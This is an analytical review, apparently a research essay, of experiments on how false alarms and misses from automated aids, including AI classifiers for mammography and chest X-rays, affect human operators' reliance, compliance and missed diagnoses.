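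The weak aid made the students worse at the task, reducing their average d′ from 1.8 to 1.6. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it because it was less accurate than they were. But even a weak aid provides some information if its errors are unrelated to the user's, and an ideal user could have reached a d′ of about 2.0 with this one. The students' average shifts were not far from ideal, so they do not seem to have done worse because they gave the aid too much weight. They may have looked at the pictures less carefully with the aid, or followed it inconsistently.

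Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, found a pattern closer to Meyer's theory. Eighty-eight participants performed a flight simulation while responding to an alarm system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Lower reliability reduced compliance only if the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and it reduced reliance only if they were mostly misses. However, participants' trust ratings suggested that false alarms also affected reliance indirectly, by lowering trust. Across the experiments, misses left compliance largely intact, but results differed on how much false alarms reduced reliance.

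### The cry wolf effect

The cry wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many false ones. It does harm when people also dismiss true alarms. The slow responses in the drone and gauge experiments are one form of it.

Airport baggage screeners interpret X-ray images professionally. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners with a simulated system that drew red frames around possible explosives. The screeners decided whether to clear each bag or send it for a further search. They also had to find guns and knives, which the system did not look for. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, gives the results for three versions of the system.

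| | Explosives flagged | False-alarm rate | PPV | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical current system | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Current system, used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

In each case, screeners accepted a share of alarms close to the PPV. This alone is not evidence of a problem, because a perfect screener, who accepts every true alarm and rejects every false one, would also accept a share equal to the PPV. But these screeners accepted some false alarms and rejected many true ones. With the typical system, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives and caught fewer of these explosives than the system alone would have. Bare explosives lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb and often look like a harmless lump.

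The screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, and alarms on complete bombs more often than alarms on bare explosives. They cleared most of the false alarms, so they sent a similar share of harmless bags for a search even with the system that gave four times as many false alarms. Hügli and colleagues interpret the dismissed alarms as a strong cry wolf effect. But a screener who inspects a framed lump and sees nothing suspicious might clear it even if earlier alarms had been right, so the cry wolf effect may be only part of the explanation.

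An even larger share of alarms would be false at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of the images screeners see there contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for tests. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the typical system's alarms would be correct.

In two experiments with drivers, a hazard warning helped only when it gave no false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam videos and played beeps to warn of hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the beep was missing on a fifth of the warning trials but never false. The 46 drivers located hazards faster when they heard it. In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard and some beeps were false. The warning had no detectable benefit for spotting hazards, whether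 it was right on 80% of trials or on 50%.

The experiments differed in how common hazards were as well as in false alarms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of false alarms. The drivers in the second experiment also located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, which left little room for a warning to improve their accuracy.

### When ignoring alarms is reasonable

People are right to ignore an alarm that carries no information. In the second driving experiment, the 50% version of the warning sounded as often on safe videos as on dangerous ones. The 80% version sounded four times as often on dangerous videos as on safe ones, so drivers who ignored it were discarding useful evidence.

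Whether to check an alarm that carries information depends on how the harm of a miss compares with the trouble of checking. If a miss is 200 times as bad as the trouble of a check, and a check always reveals the truth, checking is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above 0.5%. Checking would therefore be worthwhile even at the lower UCLA threshold, where 1.4% of alarms were right. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African air traffic system were false, which gives a PPV of 0.6%, just above the limit in this example. If misses were slightly less harmful or checks slightly slower, ignoring such alerts would be the better policy.

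Accepting a random share of alarms equal to the PPV is never better than the better of two fixed policies, accepting every alarm or rejecting every alarm. If the PPV is 0.3 and both errors are equally bad, someone who rejects every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who accepts a random 30% is right only 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If misses are much worse than false alarms, accepting every alarm is better than either. Selecting alarms helps only if the person has some other evidence about which ones are true.

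Bare explosives are difficult because a second look at the X-ray often doesn't show whether the alarm is true. CASRA therefore recommends that when the PPV is below 0.5, airports tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a further search. This would prevent screeners from dismissing true alarms, but it requires a system with few false alarms. CASRA thinks airports could search an extra 5% of bags without more staff, but not the 20% that the typical system flags.

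### Where false alarms did little harm

False alarms do not always produce a cry wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data from 497 alerts in live air traffic control that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths, 47% of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close together. Controllers were monitoring the same traffic as the system and often acted before the alert sounded, so it was usually a backup to their own judgement. This is better evidence of behaviour at work than a student experiment, though facilities differ in other ways that could hide an effect.

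Lowering the alert threshold even helped in one laboratory study. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. The simple version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the other. The 12 pilots in the second experiment detected conflicts more accurately (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and also tracked better, although they sometimes responded about a second later.

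The alert's counts make this apparent contradiction of the cry wolf effect less surprising. Lowering the threshold reduced the PPV only from 0.78 to 0.72, while the NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82. Meyer's theory would predict a small loss of compliance and a larger gain in reliance. The PPV stayed high because more than half of the events were real conflicts in one experiment and about half in the other. In the UCLA screening data, where cancer was rare, the lower threshold cut the PPV by more than half, from 3.2% to 1.4%. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with a PPV well below 0.5. They also could not fully explain the improvement in detection, which was far larger than the difference between the alerts.

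A system with many misses can be useful too. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, participants with miss-prone alarms monitored better than a group without alarms at all four levels of reliability, from about 69% to 94%. At the lowest level, however, getting this benefit took more attention and worsened their performance on another task.

The location of a false alarm mattered for professional screeners. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 99 airport screeners who each inspected 534 bags. The simulated system flagged 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. These fell only on harmless bags for one group, and only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image for a second group, an error the researchers call a miscue. A third group saw equal numbers of both.

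Screeners in all three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs and cleared harmless bags about equally fast and accurately. Increasing the number of false alarms on harmless bags from zero to 32 therefore did not measurably worsen their performance. But screeners who saw miscues missed about eight percentage points more of the knives. A frame around a harmless object may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the bag or led them to stop searching too early. All screeners saw the same total number of wrong alarms, so the experiment cannot show how they would have performed with a more accurate system.

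Mammography software can flag an examination that shows cancer but mark only harmless tissue. The mark might then draw the attention of the person reading the mammogram away from the cancer.

Drivers may also forgive an alarm if they can see why it sounded. Song and Wolfe cite studies in which "unnecessary" alarms, where the situation looked risky but turned out to be safe, reduced compliance less than alarms with no apparent cause. They suggest this may partly explain why some driving simulator studies found benefits from imperfect warnings. The number of errors may be another reason, since the simulator studies they cite exposed drivers to eight or fewer false alarms, while their own second experiment included at least 20.

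### Why false alarms might weaken reliance

Researchers have found that false alarms can affect reliance while misses do not affect compliance. One of their two main explanations is that false alarms are more noticeable. A person who checks a false alarm discovers the error at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. People may therefore conclude from false alarms that the system is generally unreliable and stop trusting its silence as well.

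This would explain behaviour in many workplaces, but it fits the blurred-image experiment poorly. Green cues in that experiment were as visible as red ones, and students received feedback after both, yet reliance still disappeared when the PPV was low. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest a weaker version, that people pay more attention to warnings than to reassurances even when both are equally visible. Measuring how well people remember each kind of error would help test this.

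The second explanation is that people are more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. Trusting silence risks a miss, so people may stop relying on it at the first sign that the system is unreliable, whatever kind of error the system makes. Complying with alarms carries less risk of a miss, so people might keep doing it after more errors. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses caused a large drop in reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger decline in the PPV.

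An ideal user would not show this effect just because misses are especially harmful. That harm would lower the criterion by the same amount at baseline, after an alarm and after silence, so it would cancel out when researchers subtract one criterion from another. The explanation must therefore also assume that fear makes people give too little weight to reassuring evidence. The students in the blurred-image experiment also lost the same ten points for either error, so any special fear of misses must have come from outside the scoring, perhaps from the word "threat" on the cues.

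Frequent alarms could also disrupt other work just by interrupting it, a possibility Dixon and colleagues raise for their gauge experiment. Interruptions cannot explain the results with blurred images, because a cue preceded every aided image and students had no second task.

In radiology, false alarms do not always stop users from relying on a classifier, so users may still examine unmarked images less carefully and overlook what it missed. In the Taib experiment, the software raised false alarms on most of the healthy cases, yet readers still overlooked cancers because it had not marked them.

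## What readers do when the classifier is wrong

Researchers first measured this kind of missed cancer with older mammography software, about 20 years before the Taib experiment. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied R2 ImageChecker, which put an average of about two marks on each examination. In an earlier British trial with 50 readers, the software had neither improved nor worsened overall sensitivity and specificity. But it had missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers respond to its misses. The researchers therefore assembled 60 examinations with 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had placed no marks in nine of those 20 cases and had marked only the wrong places in the other 11.

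Twenty readers judged the set with the marks and recalled 52% of the women with cancer. Another 19 readers judged the same set without the marks, to test whether the cancers were just hard to see. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
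| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Readers were right about 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

Readers with the software recalled fewer women in every row of the table, healthy or not. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so those with the software may have been more reluctant to recall women in general. Converting the percentages to the z scale used for the decision criterion roughly separates that reluctance from the effect of missing marks. On that scale, the gap between the groups is 0.3 to 0.4 in four rows and 0.7 for unmarked cancers. General reluctance could therefore explain about half of the gap for unmarked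 cancers, and the missing marks could explain the other half.

### Misses and false alarms with a modern classifier

Taib and colleagues tested a current product made by the company Lunit. The software had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had also raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases and left six healthy cases unmarked.

The published percentages are based on small numbers of cases. Of the 14 cancers the software missed, the median reader recalled ten (71%) without the software and five or six (39%) with it. Of the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, the median reader cleared three (21%) without the software and five or six (39%) with it. Using the software therefore made readers worse at catching the cancers it missed but better at clearing the women it wrongly flagged.

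The images were unusual in that readers working without the software recalled a larger share of the healthy women (79%) than of the women with cancer (71%). Choosing cases that the software got wrong produces this pattern, because healthy tissue that triggers false alarms tends to look like cancer, and cancers that software misses tend to look harmless.

An eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without the software and 0.44 with it. On the false alarms, their fixations were shorter with the software, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, according to the researchers' conference abstract. A passage from their journal paper, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), also describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter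 fixations to the missed cancers instead, but the researchers' own account should take precedence. Gaze did not change when the software was right.

Both changes are tiny. Over a 25-second reading, the drop in frequency amounts to less than one fixation, from about 12 to 11. That can hardly explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found unaided, unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the tumour. The unaided session always came first, so readers might also have looked less the second time because they had already seen the images. But familiarity should have changed their gaze on the other cases too, unless the correct marks drew it back.

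Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. But the images differed between these groups, and an image with many suspicious spots probably takes longer to read with or without software. The difference in reading time is therefore weak evidence that marks slow readers down or that their absence speeds them up.

A general reluctance to recall, like the one in the older experiment, could produce both main results, since a reader who recalls fewer women, with or without cancer, will miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. On the z scale, readers' willingness to recall fell by about 0.5 on the healthy cases with false alarms. The same fall on the cancers the classifier missed would have reduced sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. Sensitivity actually fell to 39%, which leaves about 12 of the 32 percentage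 points to attribute to the absence of a mark. This calculation is crude because it uses medians and assumes that the false alarms themselves had no effect. The 26 correctly marked cancers are a better test, because generally reluctant readers should have recalled fewer of those women as well.

### An invented classifier for chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that false alarms harmed readers' performance. They showed six radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and asked whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, leaving five.

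The radiologists believed they were testing several AI programs, but a researcher had chosen every output by hand. Each output, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter read it aloud. The outputs were right for 78 images and wrong for 12, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal.

Before each session with AI, the experimenter told the radiologists that the program had an AUC above 0.85, which was true of the invented outputs. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a system ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

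Each radiologist read all 90 images four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the second and third, the radiologists saw only the AI's label for each image. The experimenter told them in one of these sessions that the AI result would stay in the patient's file and in the other that it would be deleted, in varying order. In the last session, the result stayed in the file, and a box surrounded the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal".

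The table gives the radiologists' error rates on the 12 images for which the classifier's output was wrong. The rates are estimates from a statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Label, result kept | Label, result deleted | Label and box, result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) |
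| Healthy patients sent for CT | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Wrong outputs increased both misses and false alarms in every condition, although the increase in false alarms with the box was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). When the output was right, the radiologists did better with AI than without it.

Radiologists were slightly more likely to follow a wrong AI result when they believed it would stay on file. They sent 86.0% of the healthy patients with a false alarm for a CT scan, against 80.5% when they believed the result would not be kept. With five radiologists and eight images, that is a difference of about two judgements in 40. The difference in missed cancers (33.0% against 26.7%) could easily be chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI result on record, partly because they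 fear legal liability. But most of the harm remained when radiologists expected the result not to be kept, so a wrong result can mislead them even without a record. The radiologists also knew that no real patient or lawsuit depended on their answers, so a record might matter more in real practice.

In the session with boxes, the radiologists missed the four cancers that the classifier had labelled "Normal" in 20.7% of their judgements, down from 33.0% without boxes. This is odd, because those four cancers had no box. The researchers think boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every X-ray for the fourth time, so practice could have had the same effect. The radiologists also found more of the cancers that the classifier correctly called abnormal when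 they had boxes.

### Why the experiments disagree about false alarms

Both experiments found that a classifier's failure to flag cancers causes readers to miss them. Their results on false alarms were opposite. Mammogram readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women (61% instead of 79%), while chest X-ray readers sent more patients for a scan.

Reading order alone cannot explain this. In both experiments the session without AI came first, so any benefit of practice should have favoured the sessions with AI. Practice may have helped the mammogram readers clear more healthy women, but the chest radiologists also had an earlier session to practise in and still did worse with AI.

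A third experiment reversed the order. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the false boxes by hand on structures that people often mistake for tumours, such as crossing ribs and nipple shadows. The table shows how many images each radiologist judged correctly, out of 12 in each group.

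| | Healthy, no boxes shown | Healthy, false box shown | Cancer or nodule, no boxes shown | Cancer or nodule, box missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Radiologist 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

All three radiologists performed worse when shown false boxes. The session without boxes came second, so practice may have exaggerated this harm, but false alarms on chest X-rays did harm regardless of which session came first. Missing boxes worsened only one radiologist's performance, so their effect varied more among these readers than the averages in the other experiments suggest.

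Both experiments used few wrong outputs, so their results may depend on which images were chosen. Bernstein and colleagues used only eight false alarms, so a single image accounted for an eighth of the result. Their estimate of the error rate without AI is also very imprecise, with an interval from 19% to 82%. Taib and colleagues used 14 false alarms and twice as many readers, but their statistical test compared readers between sessions. The test is therefore some evidence that other readers would respond similarly to these 14 mammograms, but much weaker evidence that readers would respond this way to 14 different ones. The change in both experiments was too consistent to dismiss as noise, so the images or the displays probably differed in some way that affected readers' responses.

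One difference is that the mammogram readers had less room to get worse than the chest radiologists. Without the software, they already recalled 79% of the healthy women, so false alarms could add at most 21 percentage points. The chest radiologists started at 51%. A high starting rate can hide harm from the software, though it would not produce an improvement.

The bare "Abnormal" label gave no location, but this explains little of the disagreement. Without a location, a radiologist who found nothing suspicious could not tell what had triggered the label and dismiss it. An outline on a mammogram lets the reader inspect the spot and recognise, say, a harmless lymph node. But adding a box to the label reduced wrong referrals only from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference that may be due to chance, and the boxes in the Matsumoto experiment misled all three radiologists.

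Low scores explain more, because the threshold in the Taib experiment was only 10 out of 100 and many "alarms" may have looked to readers like a sign that the spot was probably harmless. On the healthy mammogram with regions scored at 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot for recall without the software and only two did so with it, according to AuntMinnie. A score of 35 is reassuring to a reader who already finds a spot suspicious. The UCLA data support this interpretation of low scores, since women in the software's intermediate category were slightly less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened. The invented chest program, by contrast, had only two outputs, and its "Abnormal" label did not indicate any uncertainty.

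*AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (RSNA, 2025) describes a similar case from another eye-tracking experiment. Seven of 12 radiologists recalled a healthy 52-year-old woman when they read her mammogram without AI, but the software rated her as low risk, with no region scoring 40 or more. Unlike a box without a score, which only adds suspicion, a score like that gives the reader a reason to reconsider.

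Users' expectations also differed. The chest radiologists had heard that the program was good, and it did perform well on their test set. It labeled 41 of 45 cancers and 8 of 45 healthy cases "abnormal", so the label multiplied the odds of cancer by about five. An ideal user would often have followed the label and sometimes been wrong as a result. In the Taib test set, the software correctly marked 65% of the cancers but also marked 70% of the healthy cases. The presence of a mark was therefore no evidence of cancer, and a reader who noticed how often marks fell on harmless tissue had good reason to discount them.

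The older mammography experiment fits this explanation. Its readers had learned in training how often the software placed marks and had seen examples of inappropriate ones. They then judged healthy cases that the software had marked at least as well as readers without the software did. Radiologists can also be wary of AI alarms in actual screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, which also used Lunit software. Radiologists in that trial gave less weight to a flag from the software than to one from a colleague.

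But low expectations cannot fully explain the results of the Taib experiment. Readers who ignored the marks would have recalled the same 79% of healthy women as before, not 61%. Sceptical readers should also have distrusted the absence of a mark. If cancers without a correct mark are counted as unmarked, 14 of the 20 unmarked cases had cancer, so the absence of a mark was, if anything, a slight sign of disease. Yet readers passed more of those cancers as normal.

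The best explanation combines the two. Expecting false alarms protected the mammogram readers from harm, and low scores produced the improvement, perhaps along with practice or a general reluctance to recall. Experience may also have contributed, since the mammogram readers had a median of 14 years and the six chest radiologists had between one and 14. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, false alarms on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers, but very experienced readers rated as many scans unremarkable as before.

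An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all readers the same information about the software and showing them the same false alarms with a low score, a high score or no score. If scores are responsible, only the low ones should help readers clear healthy patients. Until someone runs this experiment, the Taib result doesn't justify assuming that readers will safely dismiss false alarms from a product that displays boxes or labels without scores.

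### How silence leads to a missed cancer

A reader can miss a cancer because they never look at it, or because they look at it and judge it harmless. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* calls these faulty search and faulty decision making. Readers often look at an abnormality without recognising it, and the paper cites research in which radiologists looked longer at abnormalities they missed than at ones they detected.

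A reader may search an image for less time if the classifier leaves it unmarked. Every search has to stop at some point, and it makes sense to stop sooner when cancer seems unlikely. Psychologists have found that people who search images miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Leaving an image unmarked has the same effect as a fall in prevalence. At the lower UCLA threshold, for example, the odds of cancer in an unmarked image were about a tenth of what they were before the classifier was used.

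It is therefore reasonable for readers to shorten their search somewhat, as Alberdi and colleagues note. But readers who have learned to trust an absence of marks get no signal when it becomes less reliable. All 20 readers who used the software in their study had also used it in the earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two thirds, and the researchers did not warn the readers. Of the ten who later completed a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

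Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna quoted by Hall, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good software might overlook a change in its performance after the software or the mammography machine is updated.

Marks can also change where readers look within an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With the software, the radiologists looked at the region containing the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their fixations covered only 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their total reading time hardly changed, so they had shifted attention from the rest of the breast to the suspicious regions.

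Using the software helped radiologists on average, raising the AUC of their own judgements from 0.93 to 0.97. But if the software marks the wrong place, the cancer lies in a part of the breast that readers now examine less, so they may miss it. In the older experiment, when the software had marked only the wrong places, readers using it correctly recalled 53% of the women with cancer, compared with 66% for readers without it.

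Radiologists seem to spend less time, as well as less attention, on cases with low AI scores. Jessie Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds, while sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show that faster reading caused the additional misses.

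Marks do not always narrow the search. The three chest radiologists in the Matsumoto experiment spent 4.9 seconds longer on average on X-rays with a correct box, and their eyes covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They also reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the abnormality fast and then checking thoroughly. However, the radiologists saw the boxes in the first session, when the images were new to them, and people may search unfamiliar images for longer anyway. The gaze analysis also covered only correctly boxed abnormalities, so it cannot show what the radiologists did when a box was missing.

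Missing boxes misled Radiologist 2 the most, and Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader. On the correctly boxed X-rays, this radiologist took a median of about five seconds and looked at 53% of the lungs, while the other two took 13 to 15 seconds and looked at 74% to 86%. Radiologist 2's answers agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on 95% of all images. In the first session, when other images had boxes, Radiologist 2 recognised only two of the 12 unmarked abnormalities. When no images had boxes, Radiologist 2 read even faster, at a median of 4.4 seconds, but recognised eight of the same 12. A habit of quick reading therefore cannot explain the poorer result in the first session. The missing boxes must have shortened the search further on those images or changed the decision.

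There is some evidence that readers' decisions change when the software marks nothing. In the older British trial, readers were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the results, they found that readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. The researchers suggest that readers took the absence of a mark as reassurance about something they had already noticed, although the software was only meant to help them find suspicious spots. If the readers followed the instructions, the software could not have shortened their first look at the films and could only have influenced how they interpreted them.

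The chest X-ray results suggest the same thing. When the radiologists worked without AI, they missed almost none of the four cancers that the program later labelled normal, so these cancers were easy to see. When told that the AI result was "Normal", they missed between a fifth and a third of them. A brief search should usually find an obvious tumour, which makes it more likely that the radiologists saw something and dismissed it, though no eye tracker recorded where they looked. Requiring a full search of every image would prevent misses in which the reader never looks at the cancer, but it would not help a reader who finds the cancer and then dismisses it because the software didn't flag it.

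## What makes a reader more likely to follow a wrong output

In the Matsumoto experiment, missing boxes badly misled one radiologist but did the other two no harm. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by the reader's experience and confidence, time pressure, and the kind of decision being made.

### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

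| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Pull of suggestions that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 2.4 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the researchers' measure of how strongly readers followed wrong suggestions that exaggerated the suspicion of cancer.

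All three groups did far worse when the suggestion was wrong, and the least experienced did worst. But the experiment included no readings without a suggestion, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap between the groups. Anyone can copy a correct suggestion, but when it is wrong, readers have to find the right category alone, and inexperienced readers are less able to do so even if they ignore the AI. The last column is better evidence of automation bias, since a lack of skill would not by itself push errors towards the suggested category. Sánchez adds that the figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the tool.

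*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* separates the effect of the AI from differences in skill by having nine readers rate the same brain scans with and without a commercial product. At the places where the product raised false alarms, all three experience groups rated an aneurysm "certainly absent" about equally often without it (60% to 63%). With it, that share fell to 23% among trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology experience and to 47% among board-certified radiologists, but stayed at 63% among neuroradiologists. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually suggestible trainee could account for much of the difference.

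Qualified radiographers resisted wrong outputs better than students did. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and radiographers' by 4.3%.

The trainees in the aneurysm experiment also gained the most from the product. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups already found nearly every aneurysm without help. Less skilled readers have good reason to give an output more weight, but this also makes them more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

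This trade-off may explain why experience predicted so little in a much larger experiment. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 chest X-ray findings with and without AI. They measured how much closer the AI brought each radiologist's estimates to reference estimates from experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who would gain. The radiologists who were expected to gain more, based on these three traits, improved by 0.07 points on average, and the others improved by 0.09.

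Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong outputs. If inexperienced radiologists follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, their extra gains and extra losses can cancel out. The result therefore does not contradict the mammography and aneurysm experiments, which measured the effect of wrong outputs separately.

The size of the AI's error mattered much more than the radiologist's background. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 16.8 points, although few estimates fell into this group. The harm did not level off for the largest AI errors, which suggests that radiologists did not reliably recognise even glaring ones.

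Yu and colleagues also show how an experiment can wrongly suggest that weak readers benefit most from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on an image the first time will probably do better the second time, with or without AI, because of regression to the mean. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured unaided skill and the effect of AI on the same images, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate images for the two measurements.

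Expertise did not visibly protect endoscopists from following wrong AI outputs in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus with and without AI. The table uses the published counts but includes only decisions in which following the AI would have changed the answer.

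| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, AI wrong: switched to the wrong answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Wrong alone, AI right: switched to the right answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |

Experts made harmful switches as often as non-experts and helpful ones less often. But four experts and five harmful switches are too few to rule out a real difference, and the non-experts were also experienced, reporting an average of ten years of clinical practice.

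There is even less evidence from pathology. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists classified 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. The AI raised the share of invasive cancers they recognised from 83% to 89%. But in five readings, a pathologist who had recognised a cancer without the AI missed it when using the AI, which had missed it too. These slides were hard to read, for example because the tissue had been crushed or cut at an angle.

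Two specialists who missed a cancer by following a wrong output still diagnosed a high-grade precancer. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist made more dangerous errors, accepting outputs of low-grade precancer or benign tissue even though the screen labelled the AI's confidence as low. The researchers treat this as a warning about young pathologists, but five readings are too few to establish a pattern, and the non-specialist lacked specialist knowledge rather than years of practice.

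Experience with the specific task probably makes readers less likely to change a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, but it does not prevent it. Even the experienced mammogram readers in the Taib experiment missed many cancers that they had caught unaided.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with a ten-second countdown on half of the images. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share that one type of DNA test requires. In 560 estimates with AI, the experts switched from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times.

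Even so, their estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Both results are possible because a small shift near 25% can change the verdict. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and an expert first answers 45%, then 24% after seeing the AI's estimate. The error has shrunk from 15 percentage points to six, but the verdict is now wrong because the answer has fallen below 25%.

Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, chance could explain that difference.

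A model that uses all 560 estimates gives stronger evidence. It treats the final answer as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI estimate

The constant can differ between experts to account for people who habitually estimate high or low. Unlike the weight of advice, the model can include cases where the expert's first estimate equals the AI's. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

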